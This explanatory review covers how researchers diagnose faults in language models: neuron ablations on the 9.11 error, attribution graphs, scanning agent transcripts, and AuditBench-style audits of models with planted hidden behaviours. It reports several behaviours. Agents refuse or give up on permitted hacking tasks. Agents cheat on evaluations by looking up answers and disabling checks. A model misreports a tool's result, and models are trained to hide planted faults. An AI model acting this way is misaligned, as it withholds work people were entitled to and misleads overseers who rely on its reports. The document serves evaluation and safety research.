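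In Monitor's last step, a language model groups the highlighted neurons by their descriptions and flags themes that look out of place. For the 9.11 question, the flagged themes included the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Either could explain the error, since the date 9/11 comes after 9/8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. But the automatic descriptions can be too narrow, so a "Bible verse" neuron may also respond to many other things.

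### Switching off 500 neurons

Meng and colleagues set groups of neurons to zero and measured how often Llama chose the larger number in 1,280 comparisons between decimal numbers.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54% to 57% |
| 500 neurons linked to Bible verses | 76% |
| Combined set from several themes | 79% in the table, 77% in the text |

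The random neurons test whether disturbing any group of this size would correct the model's mistake. With 1,280 comparisons, the standard error of each percentage is a little over one point, so the random groups made no clear difference. The Bible-verse neurons make up only about 0.1% of all neurons, but they raised accuracy by 21 points, or about 270 more correct answers, which is too large a gain to be explained by chance. Two different figures are reported for the combined set, probably by mistake, but neither is much better than the result for the Bible-verse neurons alone.

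This is good evidence that the 500 neurons contribute to the errors, but weaker evidence about how they do so. Meng and colleagues give three reasons for caution. Another theme that Monitor flagged had no effect, so a suspicious theme can be irrelevant. The choice of neurons may be overfitted, meaning it suits these comparisons better than others. The neurons may also just add noise to the model's handling of numbers, in which case removing them would help even if the model never treats 9.11 as a verse.

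A developer could test the noise explanation by comparing two kinds of number pairs. The order of 9.8 and 9.11 depends on whether they are read as verses or decimals, but 9.12 comes before 9.15 either way. If the model confuses decimals with verses, switching off the neurons should help mainly with pairs like 9.8 and 9.11. If the neurons only add noise, switching them off should reduce whatever errors the model makes on both kinds of pairs.

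Random neurons are also a fairly weak control, because many of them are probably inactive on the question. A stricter control would use 500 neurons with similar activations or attributions but unrelated labels. The flagged theme that had no effect partly serves this purpose.

The developer also needs to check a repair for side effects. They could ask the edited model about Bible verses, or whether software version 9.11 is newer than version 9.8, which it is.

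A commenter on the LessWrong post *Introducing Transluce: a letter from the founders* used Monitor on a different mistake, Llama's claim that "berry" contains no "r". The commenter found active neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" can mean rupees. After the commenter suppressed them, Llama answered correctly. This explanation is plausible, but the commenter tested only this question and didn't try suppressing random neurons for comparison.

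### The same error and the format of the prompt

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), a preprint from August, gives a different account. Sandoval asked the same model the same question in three formats. Llama always said that 9.11 was bigger when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it. It was wrong 95% of the time in its official chat format, and always right when the only addition was the word "Answer:" after the question.

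Sandoval then transplanted activity from the format that worked into one that failed:

1. Run the model on the "Answer:" prompt and save the output of the attention heads in layer 10.
2. Run it on the "Q:" prompt and replace the output of the same heads with the saved version.
3. See which number the model says is bigger.

The transplant corrected the answer, and the reverse transplant made the working prompt fail. Attention output from layer 9 or 11 had no such effect, and copying all of layer 10 produced gibberish. Sandoval reports that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough, but that seven always failed and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked.

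The effect of the format is believable, because anyone can check it by typing in the prompts. The evidence for the paper's other claims is much weaker than its statistics suggest. Sandoval reports success in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, with a confidence interval from 99.7% to 100%. But the model always picked its most probable token, so repeating the same prompt should give the same answer every time, and the 1,000 trials amount to roughly one observation.

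Five pairs of numbers provide a better test. With the "Q:" format, the model got only two of them wrong, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11. The transplant fixed the error on the first pair but not the second. The reported success rate of 80% apparently includes the three pairs that the model had already answered correctly.

The claim about even-numbered heads needs independent replication. Trying every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, as the paper describes, would take about 6.6 million runs. Finishing them in the four to five hours of computing reported for the whole project would require more than 360 runs a second on one processor. The paper also contradicts itself about whether single even heads succeed.

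Sandoval also reads a next-token prediction from each of the model's intermediate layers, and finds that with the working prompt the prediction settles on "9" at layer 25. He treats this as a commitment to 9.8, but 9.11 starts with the same token, so this result does not separate the right answer from the wrong one.

Even a transplant that works reliably may not have changed how the model compares numbers. The copied activity comes from a run that was heading towards the correct answer, so the transplant may only have carried over that answer. Copying activity from an "Answer:" prompt about two other numbers would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model then answered the original question correctly, the transplant would have changed the comparison.

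### Two repairs for one error

The two accounts would conflict if each claimed to have found the only cause. Sandoval provides some evidence that the neurons alone don't cause the error. Ten neurons he listed as responding to "9.11" had similar activations in the chat format, which usually fails, and the simple format, which works. The largest difference was 0.12, from 1.68 to 1.80. If the neurons linked to verses and dates behave the same way, their activity cannot be enough to cause the error.

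They could still contribute to it. Suppose that in the failing format the score of "11" exceeds the score of "8" by 1.0, and that this lead is the sum of three parts:

| Source | Contribution to the lead of "11" |
|---|---|
| Attention, as changed by the format | +1.2 |
| Neurons linked to verses and dates | +1.3 |
| Everything else | −1.5 |
| Total | +1.0 |

Removing the first part leaves a lead of −0.2, and removing the second leaves −0.3, so the model answers correctly in both cases, even though neither part causes the error by itself. Subtracting 1.1 from the score of "11" just before the model picks a token would also fix the answer, although nothing is wrong with the step that picks the token.

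The two parts may also be causally linked. Attention in layer 10 passes information to every later layer, so a different format may change how later neurons respond to the numbers. To test this, a developer could run the same 1,280 comparisons in all three formats with neither repair, with each repair alone, and with both. If the attention repair works by changing the verse neurons, also switching those neurons off should bring little further improvement.

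Sandoval also tried to repair the error by changing neurons' activations, and failed. He chose the eight neurons whose activation rose most in the chat format, set them to values from zero to −5, and in a second experiment pushed them towards their values in the working format. He concludes that the same neurons are needed for correct and incorrect answers. But his results for eight neurons chosen by one method are weak evidence about the 500 that Meng and colleagues chose by another. Sandoval describes the published gain from those 500 as a 21% reduction in the error rate, but the rate fell from 45% to 24%, which is 21 percentage points, or almost half.

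Apparently no one has published a test of whether leading models from 2026 still make the 9.11 error. Sandoval's comparison covers only older open models, including Pythia, Gemma, Llama and Mistral, and reports error rates from 5% to 100%. Those rates are doubtful because he says he ran each model ten times, and ten runs cannot produce a rate of 95% or 85%. A developer can easily check a current model, but should use many pairs of numbers and several formats, because Llama compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in the same "Q:" format in which it fails on 9.8 and 9.11.

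### Wrong signs in longer calculations

Both 9.11 studies used one small model. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) ran the same causal test on five larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They studied solutions in which the model writes a wrong plus or minus sign but does the remaining arithmetic correctly. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated a determinant (a number computed from a grid of numbers) as 323 instead of 83 because of a single wrong minus sign.

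They used two tasks, determinants and integration by parts, a method in calculus. They chose the layers to edit and set the criteria for success using a first batch of 1,000 solutions, then recorded those criteria and their predictions before scoring a second batch of 2,253. This design addresses the overfitting that Meng and colleagues worried about.

For each solution, software feeds the model's text back into it, up to the sign in question. At each layer, the software then subtracts the other sign's score from the score of the sign the model wrote. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, this difference peaked in the last quarter of the layers. By the usual standards, Agarwal and colleagues had found the layers that determine the sign.

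They then identified a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to "minus" and subtracted it at the layers that contributed most to the sign. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs. The table shows how subtracting the "minus" direction at the strongest setting affected determinants. It combines both batches, except for the figure for Llama's wrong solutions, which uses only the second.

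| Model | Errors with the peak in the last quarter of layers | Minus signs changed in wrong solutions | Minus signs changed in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 63% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 1% |

The edit works in four of the five models, but it doesn't target mistakes specifically. In each of those four, it changed a larger share of the minus signs in correct solutions than in wrong ones. In Llama, it changed 131 of the 138 minus signs in correct solutions and none of the plus signs. The direction therefore represents the minus sign rather than a mistake. Testing only the wrong solutions would have made the edit look like a successful fix. Even in those solutions, 9 of the 42 signs changed in Llama had been correct.

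Phi-4's signs peak late more consistently than any other model's, yet on the second batch the edit changed only about 4% of them in either task. In Llama, the same edit changed 13 of 14 in the calculus task. Phi-4 spreads the computation over about 15 layers, and its median lead in determinant errors is 17.8, or odds of about 54 million to one. Replacing the contributions of its 15 most important layers with their averages lowered the lead by only 1.34.

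An ablation that has little effect is poor evidence that the removed part is not involved. In most of the models, removing the sign direction from one layer had almost no effect, because other layers push the same way. In Llama, removing it from five layers together cut the lead by 4.25 for determinants and 7.09 for calculus, more than removing it from any of 40 random sets of five layers. Someone who tested one layer at a time could easily conclude that most of those five layers didn't matter.

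Transplanting activity between solutions had similar limits. Copying activity from correct solutions into wrong ones fixed almost none of them, although the reverse made 79 of 107 correct answers wrong in Mistral. Sandoval's transplant worked in both directions, but on essentially one question.

Agarwal and colleagues scored 29 predictions, and 23 came true, including the prediction that Phi-4 would resist the edit. Their explanation of why some models resist is less convincing. They say layers that always push towards minus are easy to override, while layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen are not. But Llama is their clearest example of amplification, and its signs are among the easiest to change. The size of the lead and the number of layers involved seem to explain Phi-4's resistance better.

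The tests also measured only the sign. At high settings, solutions the model continued on its own often ended without a readable final answer, so the study does not show how many final answers the edit would correct.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active neurons or features does not show how one leads to another, or to the output. Anthropic noticed this when it studied how well interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other, and was sometimes actively misleading.

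An attribution graph draws these connections for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a network called a transcoder to imitate the neurons in a layer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the neurons' output instead of reconstructing its own input. Replacing the neurons with transcoders gives a replacement model, which computes with features instead of neurons.

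The graph has a node for each input token, active feature and likely output token, and arrows from earlier nodes to later ones. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of an arrow from a feature s to a target t as

weight = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the change in t for each unit of that activation. A feature with an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Software then removes the weakest arrows so that a person can read the rest. The graph describes the replacement model, so its arrows are hypotheses about the original until someone tests them there.

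Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using such a graph. An automated audit had found that Claude sometimes misreported what a tool returned. In one test, the tool gave the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492, and Claude claimed that it had returned the correct one, 491. Active features related to bugs and deception suggested that Claude might be lying, but the graph suggested a more innocent explanation: Claude had already computed 491 while reading the question, and an "ends in 91" feature from that point outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

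The graph was useful here because it offered an alternative to a misleading list of features. But the audit had found the fault before anyone drew the graph, and the graph explains only one episode. To confirm the explanation, Anthropic would have to suppress the "ends in 91" feature, see whether Claude then reported 492, and repeat this with other problems.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using a graph to find a fault. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve problems step by step and drew a graph for each step. They then tested whether a classifier could recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected.

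On arithmetic, the classifier scored a random wrong step higher than a random correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best simpler method. It would still be poor at flagging errors in practice, because catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean also flagging 37% of the correct ones. On school maths word problems, it scored the wrong step higher 70% of the time. A classifier trained only on arithmetic did so 57% of the time on those problems, where guessing gives 50%, so wrong steps seem to leave different traces in different tasks.

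One flagged step came from the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Llama added 5 and 9 correctly, then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the second 7. In the graph, a last-layer feature associated with multiplication was very active. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

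These edits are good evidence that the features affected those two answers. Zhao and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and they don't report whether the same edits correct other expressions. They also used a version of Llama with transcoders in place of its neurons, so the edits may not work in the ordinary model.

*CodeCircuit* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model wrote a faulty line in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. Setting one feature to zero made the model write the correct line. This result also comes from only one program, and labeling the feature a "greedy matching" habit is an interpretation.

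Such labels can be wrong even when the edit is carried out correctly. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports an attempt to switch a model's output from Kansas to New Hampshire by suppressing the Kansas features and strengthening the New Hampshire ones. The suppression worked, but the model wrote about Oklahoma City and Tulsa instead of Concord, New Hampshire's capital. The features labelled as New Hampshire did not carry enough of the information the model needed to name Concord.

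Researchers do not seem to have published a case in 2025 or 2026 in which they found a fault with an attribution graph and then confirmed its cause on new inputs. Zhao and colleagues' multiplication feature would be a good candidate for such a test. A developer could collect 200 new expressions in which Llama multiplies too early and 200 in which multiplying first is correct, then run all 400 with the feature set to zero and again, as a control, with a random feature of similar activation set to zero. If the multiplication feature causes the fault, zeroing it should improve Llama's answers to most of the first group. If it simply represents multiplication, zeroing it should make many of the answers to the second group wrong.

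## Reading agent transcripts in bulk

Attribution requires a specific wrong token to explain, but agents often fail without producing one. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a message, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and continues until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. The transcript records the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and their results.

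Most agent benchmarks score each run as a pass or a fail. If an agent passes 40% of its runs, the failures may include tasks that were too hard for it, tasks it refused, runs in which a tool was missing, and correct answers that the grading script rejected. These problems need different fixes, but the pass rate doesn't distinguish them. The transcripts usually show why a run failed, but many are as long as a novel, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, elsewhere gives a lower figure of more than 10,000 words. Even at that length, reading the 6,390 transcripts in its study would take one person about two years of full-time work.

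### Nine agents on 71 hacking tasks

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string by solving a security puzzle. The models came from two developers and are labelled A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

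The researchers read a sample of failed runs, then plotted simple properties of all the transcripts, including the number of messages in each. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of B4's had close to 800. In those transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually typed into the tool for submitting flags. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. All these runs counted as failures in B4's pass rate, although they don't show whether B4 could have solved the tasks.

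Another display had one row for each failed run and one cell for each message, in order. The researchers shaded one copy by the length of the model's comments and another by the length of its commands. For A1, B2 and B3, the comments grew longer as the run went on, and the commands tended to disappear where the comments were long. These agents were giving up, either claiming that the task was impossible or asking for help from a user who did not exist.

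To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 read messages one at a time and decide whether each contained a given statement or something equivalent.

| What they counted | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with a stock refusal | Text search | 30% for B4, 10% for B5 |
| Transcripts with a usage-policy warning | Text search | 31% for B5 |
| Messages giving up or turning to the user, on ten unsolved tasks | Language model | 20% to 60% for B1, B2 and B3 |
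| Messages with a tool call | Simple count | Under 75% for B1, B2 and B3 |

The UK AI Security Institute's shorter summary differs slightly from the full study. It reports that several agents gave up in about 30% of messages, and that two agents called a tool in under half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn. It also attributes the 10% refusal rate and the policy warnings to different agents, while the full study attributes both to B5. It leaves out B4's refusals, which were the most serious problem.

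The refusals are well established, because a search for an exact phrase is unlikely to be wrong. The figures for giving up are less certain, because the researchers only spot-checked GPT-4.1's decisions. They also didn't rerun the tasks with the refusals or tool use corrected, so it's unknown how many more B4 could have solved. B5's 55% may be too low for the same reason.

### Seven steps from a question to a count

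*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this kind of work. Its example, which also concerns hacking tasks, uses Inspect Scout, an open-source program that the UK institute built with the company Meridian Labs.

1. State the purpose. They wanted to know whether the test had worked as intended.
2. Prepare the records. They removed incomplete runs and put model names, tasks and scores into a standard format. Scout shows the result as a database of transcripts that the user can filter.
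3. Explore. They searched the messages and read some low-scoring runs, in which agents called steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. It also helps to read runs that succeeded suspiciously fast or nearly hit a limit.
4. Define the behaviour. "Did the test work?" became "Did the agents refuse?", with a list of what counts as refusing.
5. Build a scanner, a program that checks every transcript for the behaviour.
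6. Validate the scanner by comparing its labels with a person's.
7. Count the labels and compare them across models or tasks.

The first scanner was a text rule that looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others that used different words. A rule like this can also mistakenly flag an agent that writes "sorry, wrong folder" and carries on working.

They replaced it with a language-model judge, which reads the whole transcript and assigns one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent refuses at some point but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) or critical refusal (it never tries). They tried the judge on ten transcripts, then ten more. Sometimes the judge continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so the prompt must clearly mark where the transcript begins and ends. Scout shows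 each label with the judge's explanation and the messages it cites, so the user can check the label without reading the whole transcript.

To validate the judge, a researcher labelled transcripts by hand in Scout, which then compared the judge's labels with the researcher's. On 400 transcripts, the judge had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused and chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, and it doesn't give the number of refusals among the 400.

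After reviewing the results, the team also widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, then checked the new definition against the same validation set. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend using a fresh set, which would be a fairer test. Some of the agents that gave up had blamed a problem with the test's software. If they were right, the wider definition counts a fault in the test as a refusal by the model.

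### Why a rare behaviour yields mostly false alarms

Suppose a developer builds a scanner to find transcripts in which an agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. To validate it, the developer labels 100 transcripts that contain this behaviour and 100 that don't. The scanner flags 90 of the first group, so its recall (the share of real cases it flags) is 90%. It also flags two of the second group, so its precision (the share of flags that are real cases) is 90 out of 92, or 98%.

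The developer then runs the scanner on 10,000 new transcripts, 50 of which contain the behaviour.

| | Validation set | New transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with the behaviour | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 45 |
| Transcripts without it | 100 | 9,950 |
| False alarms | 2 | 199 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 98% | 18% |

The scanner is exactly as good as before, but more than four flags in five are now wrong, because there are so many more transcripts in which it can raise a false alarm. In general,

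precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the recall, f is the share of harmless transcripts that the scanner flags, and b is the share of all transcripts that contain the behaviour. If b were 20% instead of 0.5%, precision would be 92%.

A chart of flags would put the rate of the behaviour at 2.4%, nearly five times the true figure. It could also make one model look worse than another only because its ordinary messages confuse the scanner more often. The developer can try to correct the rate with

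b = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

which gives the right answer here, 0.5%. But the estimate of f comes from two false alarms in 100 transcripts, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. That range is far too wide for the correction to be useful.

Reading all 244 flagged transcripts and keeping the 45 real cases is more reliable. This doesn't recover the five cases the scanner missed, which are among the 9,756 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 300 of those would have only about a 14% chance of including at least one.

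Evaluators therefore often start with a scanner that flags too much. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, describes this approach in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. To find cheating, its judges might flag every internet search, and people then review the flags and tighten the rules. Kirgis and colleagues add that the standard of proof depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a few dangerous incidents can tolerate many false alarms, but someone estimating a rate or comparing models needs to measure both false alarms and missed cases.

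### The judge as a source of error

In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) built a scanner in Inspect Scout that checks whether a model's written reasoning fits its answer. The test set had 60 transcripts, many of them real ones that Santano altered to introduce a mismatch. In one, a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown command, then announces that it will shut down. Santano gave the same prompt and transcripts to three judges.

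| Judge | Mismatches it found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 96% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39% | 92% | 55% |

The choice of judge made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed about three in five mismatches, which could have led a developer to conclude that the problem was rare. Its score may be low partly because it often failed to return its decision in the required form. Switching to Opus improved the scanner more than the many rounds Santano spent refining it with Haiku. But even Opus never correctly labelled any of the five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicts itself. These figures are rough because fewer than 40 of the transcripts contain a mismatch.

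Santano then used Opus to scan answers from other models. On a set of ethics questions, it flagged about 1% of the answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These flags could all be false alarms. The test set has fewer than 30 transcripts without a mismatch, so even if Opus flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be about 10%.

The highest rate was 26%, for Gemini on a multiple-choice test, mostly because its reasoning looked too thin to support the answer. But Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning, which may leave out steps that support the answer. GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning under its default settings, so Santano had to leave it out.

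CAISI tries to reduce such errors by averaging the ratings of three judges. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each judge receives the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat with examples, and the intended solution, then rates its confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. CAISI's published results include only findings with an average rating of at least 5. CAISI reports that giving the judges the intended solution made them much more reliable, but provides no figures. Averaging should cancel out one judge's occasional slips, though not a mistake that all three share.

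Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that makes a poor agent may still be a good judge, because looking for one behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is their response to the objection that judges themselves need to be evaluated. Their argument is plausible for behaviours as visible as a refusal, but Santano's results suggest that it is less true of subtler ones.

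### What a Docent user sees

Transluce, the organisation behind Monitor, released Docent in March 2025. In the current version, the user asks a coding assistant a question, such as why a new model does worse than the old one. The assistant writes a plan, which the user can open in Docent. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes two main kinds of step, queries that select or combine rows from the database and reading steps that send each row to a language model. Depending on the settings, Docent may wait for the user to approve each reading step before running it. It then displays the results in a table.

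In one example, a query selects 100 transcripts and a language model writes a sentence or two about the mistakes in each. Another query collects the 100 summaries, and a second model sorts them into five to ten categories. The user can also ask for a report that cites the runs behind each claim, and can then trace a category back to the transcripts. But the second model receives only the summaries, so a mistake that the first model left out can't appear in any category. The summaries can also include mistakes that didn't cause the failure.

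Transluce used Docent to examine transcripts of GPT-4o attempting InterCode, a benchmark used to assess hacking ability. GPT-4o had tried to use software packages that weren't installed in the test environment. Adding the packages raised its solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. Because the change was to the environment and not the model, this is fairly direct evidence that the missing packages had caused some of the failures. The fault was in the test, so the original score understated what GPT-4o could do.

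In a second case, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, according to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Docent found that 49% of the newer model's runs exceeded the time limit, compared with 29% of the older model's, and the summary attributes the drop to these time-outs rather than to the model's performance. That is plausible, but time-outs rose by 20 points and the score fell by only 6.5, so many of the extra time-outs were probably on tasks that the newer model would have failed anyway. Rerunning the timed-out tasks with a longer limit would show how many it could solve.

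### Cheating agents and faulty tests

Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. In CAISI's past evaluations, they found agents that looked up answers online, copied fixes from newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair, and disabled the checks that would have caught their mistakes. On one security benchmark, at least 4.8% of runs passed because the agent crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of using the intended weakness. For the other kinds of cheating they list, the figure was 0.3% or less. These figures are minimums because the judges may have missed cases.

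For Cybench, another set of hacking tasks, CAISI drew a heat map of tasks that agents solved by finding the answer online. It shows three cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for nine other models. Four cases are far too few to rank the models, especially since some had more attempts than others. The cases were also partly a result of CAISI's instructions, which hadn't told the agents that they couldn't look up the answers. CAISI has since rewritten its rules and restricted internet access.

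Kirgis and colleagues collect similar cases from several organisations. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. An overly strict check in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17%. In another study, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a test of real bug fixes. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

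Their own case study uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They measured how often an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task, a demanding standard that an agent with an 80% success rate would meet only about a third of the time. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and tasks on which better agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read the transcripts and the official answers, without seeing the grades, and judged whether each attempt should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

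Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

If the first average covers all 50 tasks, the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Removing any 25 tasks that the models nearly always fail would roughly double the average, so the increase is a sign of hidden ability only if those tasks are faulty. The manual check supports this, and another research group had already reported many of the same problems. Correcting the 25 tasks and rerunning them would be a more direct test, because some may still be hard when their instructions and answers are right.

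The transcripts also showed a difference between two models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though their overall scores were about the same. The size of that difference is uncertain with only 13 tasks, but it would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

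## Do the tools find faults that are known to be there?

When OpenAI counted goblins and CAISI searched transcripts for cheating, nobody knew how many other faults their methods had missed. To remove that uncertainty, one group can train an unwanted behaviour into a model, then give investigators the model and a set of tools without telling them what the behaviour is. The group can then count how often investigators identify the behaviour with each set of tools.

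Tests of these tools should also measure how often investigators report faults that a model doesn't have, since someone who reports every possible fault in every model will never miss a real one. This requires including some models without faults or penalizing wrong guesses.

### The AuditBench models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only with a particular subject or user. One kind of model quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third has only praise for people who say they work at Anthropic.

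There are four models for each behaviour, because the researchers planted it in two ways and then taught the model to hide it in two ways. To plant it, they used one of these:

- Transcripts: 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Documents: 40,000 invented texts that describe the model as having the behaviour.

To hide the faults, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models on answers that don't admit to them. The stronger version of this training also penalised confessions. In a March 2026 summary, they report that the models trained on documents at first confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and the models trained on transcripts on about 9%. After the stronger training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

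The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and change the model's standing instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The investigator makes 16 attempts at each model, or 896 per set-up.

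### Success rates by tool

Three of the extra tools change how the investigator queries the model. Prefilling forces the model to start its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own, and text completion has it continue text outside any conversation. Each tool also has a batch version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them and returns the results. A fourth tool supplies summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program.

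The other five tools use the model's activations. One lists the sparse autoencoder features that are active. The logit lens computes a next-token prediction from an intermediate layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The last two tools steer the model towards honesty or confessing by adding a direction to its activations.

| Extra tool | Attempts that named the behaviour |
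|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one input at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Batch text completion | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| All five activation tools, average | about 35% |

The last figure is calculated from the averages for the four kinds of model. Honesty steering lowers it a lot, and the other four activation tools average about three points above chat alone.

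The 58% for batch text completion combines two very different results. The tool found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two kinds of model trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on those trained on transcripts. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will probably reproduce some of those documents when continuing a text. The tool therefore works partly because its task resembles the training, and a developer investigating a naturally occurring fault does not know whether any such resemblance exists.

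The effect of the activation tools also depended on the training. On models trained on documents with the weaker form of hiding, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger form, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained on transcripts.

Some of the best evidence for looking inside a model comes from one that opposes AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator named this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With a list of features, including several about AI governance, it succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the batch tools. But this model was one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools. All 12 had the weaker form of hiding, so the tuning may help explain why the activation tools did better on such models.

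No activation tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic's staff. Batch user sampling, in which the model writes messages as the user, exposed the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. In these messages the model often claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated staff from different companies.

An average over all 14 behaviours can also hide what a tool adds. Chat alone was enough to find the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, so no tool could improve much on that. *Pando* (2026) argues more generally that if prompting can reveal the hidden behaviour in a test, it is hard to tell what the tools that look inside the model contributed.

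The success rates don't account for wrong guesses, so an attempt with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success. Some of the guesses counted as wrong may describe real habits, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the habits that Llama already had. Running the investigator on the original Llama would show how often ten guesses about a chatbot happen to include flattery.

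### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigation. In one test, they gave each tool's output directly to Haiku and asked it for ten guesses. In another, a judge given the answer decided whether at least a tenth of the outputs clearly pointed to it. Some tools did well on these tests but still failed to help the investigator. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

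The investigator often failed to make good use of its tools. In two thirds of the attempts that offered ordinary text completion, the investigator never used it. When it had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have written anyway. The batch versions run the tools automatically, which is probably why they did so much better than the same methods used by hand.

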